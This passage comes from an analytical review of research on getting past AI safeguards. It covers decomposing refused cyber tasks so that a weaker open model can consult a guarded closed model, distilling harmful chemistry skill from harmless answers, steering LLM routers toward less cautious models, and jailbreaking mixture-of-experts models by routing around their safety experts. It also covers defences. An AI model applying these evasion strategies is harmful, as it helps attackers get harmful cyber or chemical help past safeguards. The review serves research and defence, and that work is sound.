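- The orchestrator works with the same harness and can also question the consultant, which has the policy prompt on every question.

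A task $t$ tests the consultant's contribution only if the closed model solves it in the first version and explicitly refuses it in the second, and the orchestrator fails it in the third. Write $S = 1$ if at least one attempt solves the task and $S = 0$ if none does, and let $R$ be the set of tasks that the closed model refuses under the policy prompt. The set of candidate tasks is then

$$C = \{\,t \in R : S_{\text{raw}}(t) = 1,\; S_{\text{aligned}}(t) = 0,\; S_{\text{harness}}(t) = 0\,\},$$

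and the share of the gap that consultation closes is

$$U = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} S_{\text{assist}}(t).$$

On CyBench, a set of 43 capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 32 when it received them whole. For Gemma-4-31B, 14 of these met all the conditions. Gemma solved 8 of the 14 with GPT-5.5's help, so $U = 8/14 \approx 57\%$.

### Results on cyber tasks

The second benchmark, BountyBench, is closer to real work. The model must write an exploit for a known flaw in a real software project, and the exploit counts only if it works on the flawed version and fails on the patched one. The table shows how many candidate tasks each orchestrator solved with help.

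| Orchestrator | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

People will quote Gemma-4-31B's results, which are much better than the others. In total, across all four orchestrators and both consultants, consultation closed 35% of the gaps on CyBench and 11% on BountyBench.

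The choice of consultant made little difference. Opus has higher percentages in several rows, but it had fewer candidate tasks, and some of them were different. On the tasks that qualified for both consultants, Muse-Glimmer solved the same six with either one.

The choice of orchestrator mattered far more, as it had in 2024. With GPT-5.5 on CyBench, Gemma-4-12B's candidate tasks included at least seven that Gemma-4-31B had solved without a consultant, so its list was probably easier on average. It still solved only 2 of 21. Size can't fully explain the difference, because Muse-Glimmer is almost as large as Gemma-4-31B and made no progress on BountyBench.

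Russinovich and colleagues examined one BountyBench task where Gemma and Muse-Glimmer differed. Gemma asked three questions, each about the obstacle it faced, and tried every answer before moving on. Muse-Glimmer asked up to 27 questions in a single attempt. It kept asking the consultant to read files that only Muse-Glimmer could open, and repeated questions after receiving the answer. Opus explicitly refused 19 times over the three attempts, but the main problem seems to have been that a model has to be fairly good at a task to use expert advice on it.

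This suggests that consulting other models helps an orchestrator most when it is good enough to use their answers but not good enough to manage without them. Russinovich and colleagues expect larger orchestrators to gain even more. With help, larger orchestrators may well solve a larger share of the tasks they can't do alone, but they will have fewer such tasks.

### How much the cyber results prove

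The samples are small, so these success rates are imprecise. For 8 successes in 14 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 79%, and for 2 in 3 it runs from about 21% to 94%. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, and Russinovich and colleagues treat their different results with GPT-5.5 as a sign that the two models differ in how well they use advice. But the difference between 3 of 9 and 0 of 9 could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two Gemma models on CyBench is much harder to attribute to chance.

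Some of the apparent gain may come from giving the orchestrator more attempts. Suppose it solves a task alone on one attempt in five. It will fail three times in a row with probability $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$, and the task then becomes a candidate. Given three more attempts, it would solve the task at least once 49% of the time even if the consultant contributed nothing. Candidate tasks were retried only with the consultant available, so the experiment can't separate the consultant's effect from that of the extra attempts. Muse-Glimmer's six repeated successes are more consistent than lucky retries would usually be, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the consultant. Three more attempts without the consultant would have settled this with little extra compute.

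The experiment also lacks a control in which the orchestrator consults a copy of itself. Each consultation brings in a fresh model with its own workspace and up to 16 steps of work, which might help even if that model were no stronger than the orchestrator. Jones and colleagues had a baseline of roughly this kind and found that it didn't help, but their models were much weaker and weren't working as agents.

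The policy prompt that the researchers added matters more than either of these points, because it caused the refusals that the attack got around. Every candidate task is, by definition, one that GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 solved when asked directly, with its provider's safeguards switched on. A real attacker could therefore have skipped the orchestrator and asked the closed model.

Russinovich and colleagues are open about this and call the prompt a measuring instrument. They argue that it makes their test conservative, because the consultant had to answer every question under a stricter policy than usual. The test does show that a model instructed to refuse a whole task will often help with its parts. But it doesn't show that the parts would get past safeguards strong enough to stop the whole task in practice, because such safeguards might also be better at spotting the parts.

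### Biology, with real safeguards

In the biology experiment, GPT-5.5's own filters and refusals blocked the direct requests, so its direct answers scored about zero even without the added prompt. But no automatic test can check a biological plan the way a grader checks an exploit, so the results depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

An expert in biological risk drew up eight steps of a hypothetical attack, from choosing an aim to avoiding countermeasures, and wrote a 100-point marking scheme for each. Gemma-4-31B was the only orchestrator, and GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 were the consultants. In each version of the experiment, Gemma-4-31B produced 25 answers per step, or 200 in total. Grok-4.3 also marked the answers.

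| Version | Mean score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 62.3 | |
| With the harness | 75.3 | 13.0 |
| With the harness and either consultant | 83.1 | 7.8 |

According to the study's abstract, consultation raised the score from 62.3 to 83.1. By the study's own logic, the consultant accounts for only the last 7.8 points of that 20.8-point rise. The harness, which needs no closed model, accounts for the other 13.0 points, or nearly two-thirds.

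The harness also gave the orchestrator context from the marking scheme, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Some of those 13 points may therefore come from knowing more about how the answers would be marked. This is less of a concern for the consultant's 7.8 points, because the orchestrator had the same context with and without the consultant.

Grok-4.3 graded answers that it had helped to write, but the mean scores show no sign that it favoured them, since answers written with GPT-5.5's help scored the same on average. A bias towards longer or more detailed answers would be harder to detect, because it would favour both consultants equally. The system required at least ten successful consultations per answer, which may have made the assisted answers more detailed whether or not they were more correct.

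The gain varied between steps. The consultant added 11 to 15 points in three of the earlier steps, where the questions overlap with ordinary biological research. In one of the last steps it added nothing, and in another only 3 to 5 points. Russinovich and colleagues found that steps where GPT-5.5's filters blocked more questions tended to show less gain. This is some evidence that safeguards still work when a question reveals its purpose. Filtering can't fully explain the pattern, though, because Grok-4.3 has no comparably strict input filter and also didn't help with the late step that showed no gain.

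It is hard to tell how much danger the extra 7.8 points represent. Russinovich and colleagues warn that a higher score doesn't show that a plan would work. For example, the fine-tuned gpt-oss wrote well about biological threats but was worse than experts at troubleshooting. Also, a 31-billion-parameter model that anyone can download scored 62 without help.

### Refusals of whole and split tasks

The Microsoft study provides little evidence on how often closed models refuse harmful cyber work under their ordinary safeguards. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured this for a different kind of task. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in which an AI agent works inside a simulated company's databases, file stores and messaging systems. The harms include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The benchmark first appeared in June 2026,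 and they have since added newer models.

Kothamasu and colleagues gave each of seven agents every task twice, once as a single request and once in parts, six on average. GPT-4o, an older closed model, split the tasks. One agent carried out all the parts of a given task, so the experiment tested splitting tasks, not combining different models. The researchers wiped the agent's conversation history after each part to imitate an attacker who uses a new account for every part.

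Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks given whole. When the tasks were split into parts, they refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of cases. With six parts per task and independent refusals, that is a refusal rate of roughly 1% to 3% per part. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%.

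Kothamasu and colleagues showed the parts one at a time to three safety classifiers, which labelled about 97% of them benign. The agents were therefore not overlooking obvious warning signs, and a model that refused these parts would also have to refuse a lot of ordinary office work.

When agents failed to finish a split task, they had usually made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the agents' records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking.

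Splitting a task also makes it easier, because the agent doesn't have to do the planning. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, shows this best because it refused only 23.8% of the unsplit tasks. It completed about 21% of the unsplit tasks it didn't refuse, and about 33% of the split tasks in which it refused no part. Easier work probably also explains some of the rise in the other agents' success rates.

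Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks in DecompBench to split cleanly, so their results don't show how many harmful tasks can be split, only what happens when one can. For three of their agents, they compared these results with results from MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that adapts tasks from other tests. Refusal rates after splitting were 7.4% to 24.4% on MT-AgentRisk, compared with 1.8% to 6.2% on DecompBench. When a task wasn't designed to be split, its parts seem to reveal more of its purpose.

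Kothamasu and colleagues cite a real case of attackers splitting up their work, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers divided a cyberattack into phases and smaller jobs for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They relied on one company's model and didn't need a second one to hide what the jobs were for.

Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to an abliterated Llama-3.1-8B to check whether an unrestricted model could do them by itself. It completed none of them, though it never refused. But that model has only 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so it doesn't represent what attackers can now download. An attacker with an abliterated GLM-5.3 might not need to split the tasks at all, but Kothamasu and colleagues didn't test one.

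## Training an open model on another model's harmless answers

An attacker who splits a task still needs the stronger model for every attempt, and the company that runs it can close the account or tighten its filters at any time. The attacker can remove this dependence by asking a guarded closed model many permitted questions and fine-tuning an unrestricted open-weight model on the answers.

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues tested whether a student trained only on harmless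 answers also gets better at harmful tasks. In their main test, the student closed about 40% of the gap between itself and the teacher.

### How harmless answers can help

Much of what an abliterated model lacks in chemistry is ordinary skill, such as putting steps in a workable order. A guarded model shows this skill whenever it answers a harmless question in the same field.

The provider sees only the training questions, which may arrive months before anyone attempts anything harmful. The drawback for the attacker is that the trained model can draw only on what it learned from answers about other things, whereas a model consulted during the attack can work on the exact problem that comes up.

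### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). Let $m(W)$ be the weak open model's score before training, $m(F)$ its score after fine-tuning, and $m(S)$ the score of the strong model when it answers without restrictions. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}.$$

Suppose the open model scores 2 before training and 4 afterwards, and the strong model scores 7. Training has recovered 2 points of the 5-point gap, or 40%.

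A PGR of 40% means that training closed 40% of the gap between the student's original score and the strong model's, not that the student now succeeds at 40% of the tasks. PGR depends on the strong model's score as well as on the student's gain. If the strong model had scored 4.5, the same 2-point gain would have been 80% of the gap. PGR is negative if training makes the student worse, and it exceeds 100% if the student outscores the strong model.

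The published figures are averages that weight every task equally. The researchers left out any task on which the strong model's lead was four standard errors or less, because dividing by a tiny gap would give erratic results.

### The main experiment

The eight test tasks were about chemical weapons and came from earlier work on Anthropic's filters. The student models were abliterated versions of four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the harmless answers, and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet provided the upper reference score. The researchers removed questions about chemicals with an obvious weapons use so that any improvement would come from harmless material, a precaution a real attacker would have no reason to take.

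The researchers checked whether more chemistry training from any source would produce the same improvement. They trained each student model on its own answers to such questions, and separately on open chemistry textbooks, using roughly similar amounts of text. They also kept the lengths of the test answers similar, because longer answers tend to score higher.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap after training on Claude's answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest student, recovered 24.7%. Training on the students' own answers or on textbooks gave small gains or made the students worse. The students' own answers are the more convincing control, since they had the same question-and-answer form as Claude's and differed mainly in quality. The textbooks stop at undergraduate level, so the experiment doesn't show that training on Claude's answers works better than training on the research literature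 would.

### Which answers help most

Further experiments with Llama 3.3 70B varied the subject of the training material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the teacher in all of them, but the questions came from a different procedure than in the main experiment. This is probably why training on the closest harmless subject gave a slightly lower score.

| Training material | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry | 50.9% |
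| Harmless, closest subject | 33.7% |
| Harmless, same branch of chemistry but less close | 28.6% |
| Harmless biology | 16.9% |
| Harmless, different branch of chemistry | 11.2% |

Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that the student wasn't just copying Claude's style, because answers on distant subjects had much the same style and helped far less. That seems right for most of the gain. But training on biology answers still recovered half as much as training on the closest subject, and more than training on a neighbouring branch of chemistry. This may come partly from overlap between the subjects and partly from the student learning to write careful, detailed answers.

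Training on directly harmful material was still clearly more effective than training on harmless answers, even though the researchers had removed anything that mentioned the chemicals in the test. Safeguards that withheld this material reduced the recovered gap by about a third.

Using a better teacher model more than made up for that loss. When the researchers repeated the main experiment with successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the same student improved more with each new release. Training on Claude Opus 4's answers brought Llama 3.3 70B to 71.1%, well above its score with harmful material from the older Claude. On one task the student reached about 180%. All these percentages use Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance as the upper score, so they don't mean the student nearly matched Opus 4.

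An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after its release, even with the same attack, when a better teacher model becomes available to train it. A developer that tests a model by training it on answers from today's teachers will underestimate what an attacker could do with it a year later.

The amount of data also mattered, but its effect varied by task. Performance on some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples, while on others it was still improving at 10,000. In their slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Kaunismaa and colleagues said a significant gain required about 1,000 examples.

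### Skill or knowledge?

To test whether better answers came from new facts or from better use of old ones, the researchers checked how often the student named a correct overall method for four of the tasks, using 40 answers to each. After training, the rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed on the other two.

The rise amounts to four or five answers and could be chance, though Kaunismaa and colleagues regard it as evidence that harmless data can teach a model harmful facts. The fall is harder to attribute to chance. When the researchers supplied the correct method in the prompt, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one. Together, these results suggest that training mostly improved the student's general competence in chemistry. If so, an attacker who already has some of the facts would benefit more than one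 who has none.

### Why the grading method matters

Earlier work graded answers with rubrics that count how many expected technical keywords an answer contains. But an answer can contain nearly all of these keywords and still have one wrong detail that makes the procedure useless.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also used rubrics, but relied mainly on what they call anchored comparison. For each task, they collected reference answers from strong models and identified three or four subgoals that any answer had to meet. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged how well the tested answer met each subgoal compared with the references. The final score runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references needn't be correct, because they serve only as a fixed point of comparison.

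The researchers tested both methods in three ways:

| Test | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on the better of two answers | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Score of published, expert-checked procedures | 4.6 of 8 | about 40% of keywords |
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks | 2.6 of 8 | 82% of keywords |

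The experts judged 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choices 72% of the time, so counting keywords was only slightly better than measuring length.

The published procedures were for harmless chemistry, and chemists had already checked that they worked. On keyword rubrics, the procedures scored no better than answers from Llama 3.3 70B before fine-tuning, and far worse than Claude's. The researchers had drawn the keywords from strong models' answers, so the rubrics seem to have given higher scores to answers that resembled Claude's.

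That bias would be especially misleading in this experiment, because a student trained on Claude's answers picks up Claude's vocabulary. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap when graded with the rubrics, but 38.8% when graded by anchored comparison. The lower figure deserves more trust, but it may still be too high, because anchored comparison missed about half of the planted mistakes, and a student that has learned to write fluently about chemistry could easily make mistakes that are hard to spot.

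### Older models and one subject

Nobody tested any of the harmful answers in a laboratory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below the published procedures on harmless tasks, so even a student model that matched it might still write unreliable instructions.

The models are old by late-2026 standards. An attacker can now download GLM-5.3, which is far more capable than any of the four students. Training it on a closed model's answers could add only what the closed model does better, and that gap may be small in some subjects and large in others. But today's teachers are also much better than Claude Opus 4, and the experiment can't show which change matters more.

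The attack may also work unusually well in chemistry if harmless and harmful work require mostly the same skills. In their slides, the researchers leave open whether the method would work in biology, which they think may depend more on knowing particular facts.

Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which campaigns against unauthorised distillation. The finding suits that campaign, but it also shows that Anthropic's own safeguards failed to prevent the attack.

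### Later evidence

No one seems to have independently replicated the chemistry result yet. The closest later test is in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) and concerns cyber skills. OpenAI wanted to know whether it was worth hiding its models' full reasoning and showing customers only summaries.

According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security work. One copy of a student model was trained on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full text. After a little reinforcement learning, both were tested on two cyber skill benchmarks. With the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens, the copy trained on the full text scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 26.2% for the copy trained on summaries. On SEC-bench Pro, the scores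 were 38.4% and 30.6%.

The order reversed when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%, perhaps because the latter had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before finishing.

OpenAI concludes that training on a large amount of full reasoning can teach a model skills beyond the permitted tasks that the reasoning came from. The chemistry result is consistent with this, but the reported comparison doesn't include the student model's scores before training. It therefore shows that full reasoning can teach more than summaries, but not how much the student learned from either.

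Kaunismaa and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results may understate the danger. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that small models did better at maths after distillation followed by reinforcement learning than after either alone.

Distillation may also have shaped open-weight models that people already use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If this allegation by a competitor is true, some of the skill in Z.ai's open models came from closed models whose safeguards were working.

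### Filters that judge one answer at a time

A filter that blocked every harmful answer and passed every harmless one would still pass all the material this attack needs. The harm comes from what the student model later does with the collected answers, and no single answer reveals that. A more accurate filter can only stop an attacker from slipping harmful answers into the training data, and those answers account for about a third of the recovered gap in the experiment.

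A filter can do more against this attack only by blocking harmless answers too. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried their attack on a demonstration system from Anthropic whose filters had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks with few broad failures. The system refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, including some very basic ones. This stopped the original version of the attack, but few chemists would accept a system that refuses so many harmless questions.

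The researchers then asked about everyday subjects that involve some chemistry, and the system answered enough questions to train a student model. That model, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% when it learned from a similar Claude model without the filters. The filters made no measurable difference to this attack.

The weak transfer from distant subjects is more encouraging for defenders. A company might not need to restrict all of science, only the harmless material closest to dangerous subjects, which it could still offer to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. But the everyday questions worked too, so it may be hard to define which material to restrict.

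The other option is to look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic points out that a distiller's prompt may look harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The three campaigns it described in February 2026 ranged from 150,000 to more than 13 million exchanges. Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only a few thousand answers, so monitoring that catches a company copying a whole model could easily miss someone copying a single skill.

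## Weak points in automatic routing

Many AI services use a router to choose which model handles a customer's request. If one of a service's models refuses harmful requests less reliably than the others, an attacker can get harmful help by influencing the router to pick that model. The attacker doesn't have to split the task across several models and choose one for each part, or run a model of their own.

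### What a router takes in and decides

Companies use routers mainly to save money, because a cheap model can answer most everyday questions about as well as an expensive one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice was based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools and what the user explicitly asked for. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. The card doesn't list safety among these signals, though the list may be incomplete. Customers who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models, so the choice of model didn't depend only on the prompt.

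Routers now also choose models for agents. In November, Sood (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that OpenAI's Dots, which carry out tasks for users, would choose automatically among models including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and could use several for one job.

Most research covers a simpler case, with one strong, expensive model and one weaker, cheaper one. For each prompt $q$, the router estimates the probability $P(q)$ that the strong model would give the better answer. It picks the strong model if $P(q) \ge \alpha$, a threshold set by the operator, and the weak one otherwise. A higher threshold saves money by sending more prompts to the weak model. At $\alpha = 0.3$, a simple sum with $P(q) = 0.1$ goes to the weak model and a difficult bug with $P(q) = 0.6$ goes to the strong one. The estimate doesn't account for whether the request is harmful or which model would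 refuse it.

### Why the weakest model matters

Suppose the weak model gives harmful answers to a share $h_w$ of harmful prompts and the strong model to a smaller share $h_s$. If the router sends a share $w$ of these prompts to the weak model, the service as a whole gives harmful answers to about

$$H = h_s + w\,(h_w - h_s).$$

If an attacker can push $w$ towards 1, the service is only as safe as its weaker model, however well the stronger one refuses. If the two models refuse equally well, pushing $w$ doesn't help the attacker.

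Routers can send most harmful prompts to the weaker model without any manipulation. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested 50 plainly harmful prompts on three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Only 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts reached GPT-4o. GPT-4o refused all such prompts and Mistral-7B answered all of them, so the three systems would have answered 96%, 92% and 52% of the prompts.

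The routers were trained on people's votes between chatbots' answers. Of 48 harmful prompts that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled examples in that training data. A plausible explanation is that voters often preferred an answer to a refusal, which taught the routers that the less cautious model was better for such prompts.

Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon. One sent about 69% of the harmful prompts to the larger of two Llama models. The other sent only 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, but Haiku also has safety training, so those prompts may not have produced harmful answers. The test used 50 prompts and models that are now old, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how common it is in current services.

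### Three ways to manipulate a router

In January 2025, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, showed that one piece of added text could make routers send almost any query to the expensive model. This worked on open-source and commercial routers and didn't make the answers worse. A year later, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, compared three aims that such an attacker might have:

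- raising costs, by sending easy prompts to the expensive model
- lowering quality, by sending hard prompts to the cheap model
- bypassing safety, by sending harmful prompts to the model that refuses less

For the first two aims, they assume an attacker who intercepts other people's prompts and alters them on the way to the service. Bypassing safety is much easier, because the attacker only has to write their own prompts.

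Zhang and colleagues tested four routers from the open-source project RouteLLM, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. They set each router's threshold so that half of the unaltered prompts went to each model. In the most effective version of the attack, the attacker could see the router's scores and adjusted the text added to prompts to change those scores.

The easiest attack was raising costs. On school maths problems, 86% to 99% of the questions that would have gone to the weaker, cheaper model went to the stronger, more expensive one instead, which nearly doubled the stronger model's use. Lowering quality worked on 71% to 95% of questions with three of the routers but only 10% with the fourth. In the worst case, the system's maths score fell from 38 to 15. Adding text tends to make a prompt look more complicated, so an attacker can steer it to the stronger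 model more easily than to the weaker one.

The researchers measured the effect on safety with 50 harmful requests, each in a plain version and four jailbreak versions. The table shows the percentage of these 250 prompts that got a harmful answer. For the last column, a language model wrote the added text using example prompts but no scores for its attempts.

| Router | Unaltered | Attacker sees scores | Text written from examples |
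|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 45.2 | 52.4 | 47.3 |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8 | 73.4 | 63.7 |
| Comparison with past prompts | 45.2 | 58.9 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 40.4 | 39.5 | 50.8 |

The effect ranges from a large increase to none. The study's conclusion gives an average success rate above 80%, which is consistent with the results of the attacks on cost, but in the safety test the attacks diverted an average of only about 33% of the prompts that would otherwise have reached GPT-4o. The last column may also overstate how well an attacker without inside knowledge would do, because the researchers chose the example prompts using the same four routers they then attacked.

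The formula for $H$ closely matches the worst result. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% of the prompts and GPT-4o to 10.4%. The attack on the matrix-factorisation router raised the share of prompts sent to Mixtral from 50% to 96.2%, which should add $0.462 \times 65.6 \approx 30$ percentage points, and the measured rise was 30.6. If the two models had differed by only 5 points, the same attack would have added about 2. The danger to a current service therefore depends on how much worse its cheaper model is at refusing. This test paired GPT-4o with a model from 2023, so it doesn't measure that gap for current services.

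The thresholds also made two of the unaltered systems look safer than they would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues set them separately for the harmful prompts, whereas an operator would normally use one threshold for all traffic. At the higher thresholds that split ordinary questions evenly, the classifier and the matrix-factorisation router would have sent more than half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral even without manipulation.

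There is less evidence of such attacks on real services. Zhang and colleagues report that attackers got a harmful answer from GPT-5 by steering its router to a cheaper, less secure model, and that the router saves OpenAI an estimated $1.86 billion a year. Both claims come from Adversa AI, a security vendor with an interest in drawing attention to such flaws.

### A guard in front of the router

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence, also called RerouteGuard, in which a small model checks each prompt before it reaches the router. They trained the model on pairs of prompts, which matched if both were normal or both were manipulated, and mismatched otherwise. Training made its internal representations of matching prompts more similar and those of mismatched prompts less similar. The model compares each new prompt with four prompts known to be normal, and blocks it if at least three comparisons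 indicate a mismatch. This takes about 0.009 seconds.

Training on pairs seems to matter, since a version trained on single prompts wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal questions on two of the benchmarks. Simpler defences also did badly. A filter for unnatural text missed every manipulation written in ordinary language, and a vote among all four routers stopped almost no attacks, because text that fooled one router usually fooled the others.

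RerouteGuard detected over 99% of manipulated prompts. The study gives its average false alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another, and the guard also wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely difficult questions. False alarms are a bigger problem in real traffic than in a test where half the prompts are manipulated. If one prompt in 1,000 is manipulated and the guard flags 2.5% of normal prompts, it will block about 25 normal prompts for every manipulated one.

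An attacker who could see the guard's scores while adjusting the text still failed, but one with full access to the guard's weights succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the guard private. A larger gap in the evidence is that Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the guard on text meant to raise costs and didn't test it on the harmful prompts. Text that makes a prompt look simple may well resemble ordinary simple prompts more closely, which would make it harder to catch.

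### Routing for safety

An operator could instead train the router to send risky prompts to whichever model handles them most safely. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined this idea using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. A model picked at random gave harmful answers 34% of the time, compared with 3% for the safest model.

It is hard to know in advance which model will be safest on a new kind of request. When the two researchers, from the consultancy Quantiphi, chose a single model using some categories of harm and tested it on others, its harm rate was about 11%. A router trained on the same categories reduced this to about 8%, but entirely because it settled on a better single model rather than matching prompts to models. Routers did make useful distinctions between prompts when the test categories were familiar, but attackers have good reason to try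 unfamiliar ones.

The safest model refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, and using it for everything would give up the savings that routers are meant to provide.

### Routing inside one model

A mixture-of-experts model makes a similar choice many times for every token. In each expert layer, the gate scores every sub-network, or expert, on the token's current internal representation $x$ and converts the scores into weights $p_e$ that add up to 1. Only the $k$ experts with the highest weights run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

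$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_e\, f_e(x).$$

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and uses four per token. This design lets a model hold a lot of knowledge while doing only a fraction of the computation for each token. The gate learns during training which experts to use, and the price of an answer plays no part in its choices.

If some experts contribute more than others to refusing, the model is less likely to refuse a prompt whose tokens avoid those experts. Someone who runs the model can also switch those experts off. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary safety training may also leave such gaps. They trained all the weights of OLMoE, a small open research model, to refuse three kinds of jailbreak, and its rate of harmless responses rose from between 10% and 47% to at least 99%. When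 they then made the trained model use the original model's choice of experts while reading each prompt, the rate fell to between 54% and 61%.

Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the gate sending jailbreaks to experts that were already safe. The unsafe experts had improved somewhat, since the rate stayed above its starting point, but they were still vulnerable to jailbreaks that reached them.

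Training has to repair those experts instead of teaching the gate to avoid them. Liang and colleagues first identify the experts that are active more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the same request in plain form. They train only these experts to refuse, keeping the gates frozen. Then they freeze the experts and train the gates to treat the jailbreak like the plain request, and they alternate between the two steps. With the original routing restored, the trained model still gave harmless responses 94% to 96% of the time.

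Further tests support the choice of experts. The selected experts made up 10% to 15% of those in each layer. Undoing their training cut the harmless rate from 100% to 31%, while undoing the training of an equal number of random experts left it at 92%. An attack designed to route around the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% after ordinary safety training.

The near-perfect results come from training on all three jailbreaks. OLMoE models trained on only one often did no better than the original against the other two, and sometimes did worse. Training on all three also raised a Qwen model's refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 5% to 24%. About half of adaptive attacks spread over several turns still succeeded. The tests covered only three models, the largest with 47 billion parameters. The attackers controlled only the prompts, so the results don't show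 whether the repair would survive fine-tuning by someone with the weights.

Refusal doesn't depend on a few experts alone. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) removed a refusal direction from the activations of gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE as they ran. Removing it from a whole layer's output made the models answer 66% to 94% of harmful requests. A direction taken from one expert achieved 78% of that effect on average, but only 54% when restricted to the same layer and token position as the whole-layer method. Part of the refusal signal therefore bypasses the experts, and a safety instruction at the start of the conversation seemed to increase that part.

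Marbut and colleagues also looked for "safety experts" by counting which experts the gates activated more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. These experts gave better directions than randomly chosen experts only in gpt-oss-20b. The OLMoE repair selected experts differently, by comparing successful jailbreaks with refused requests, so the two results don't contradict each other. The simpler count may find experts that detect harm instead of those that produce the refusal.

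Prompts alone can also change which experts a model uses. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) used open models as stand-ins for hosted ones of the same family. Its strongest attack succeeded 39.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.8% for earlier prompt-only jailbreaks. The paper examined two possible defences separately, and neither was effective against the attack.

### Who can repair the fault

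An attacker who chooses the models by hand doesn't need to fool a router. When an attack does exploit automatic routing, how likely a fix is depends mostly on who runs the router.

| Target | What the attacker controls | Are open weights needed? | Can the operator repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service's router | The wording of prompts | No, but access to the router or a similar one helps | Yes, by changing the router or its models |
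| Experts in a downloaded model | The weights, gates and activations | Yes | Not in copies already downloaded |
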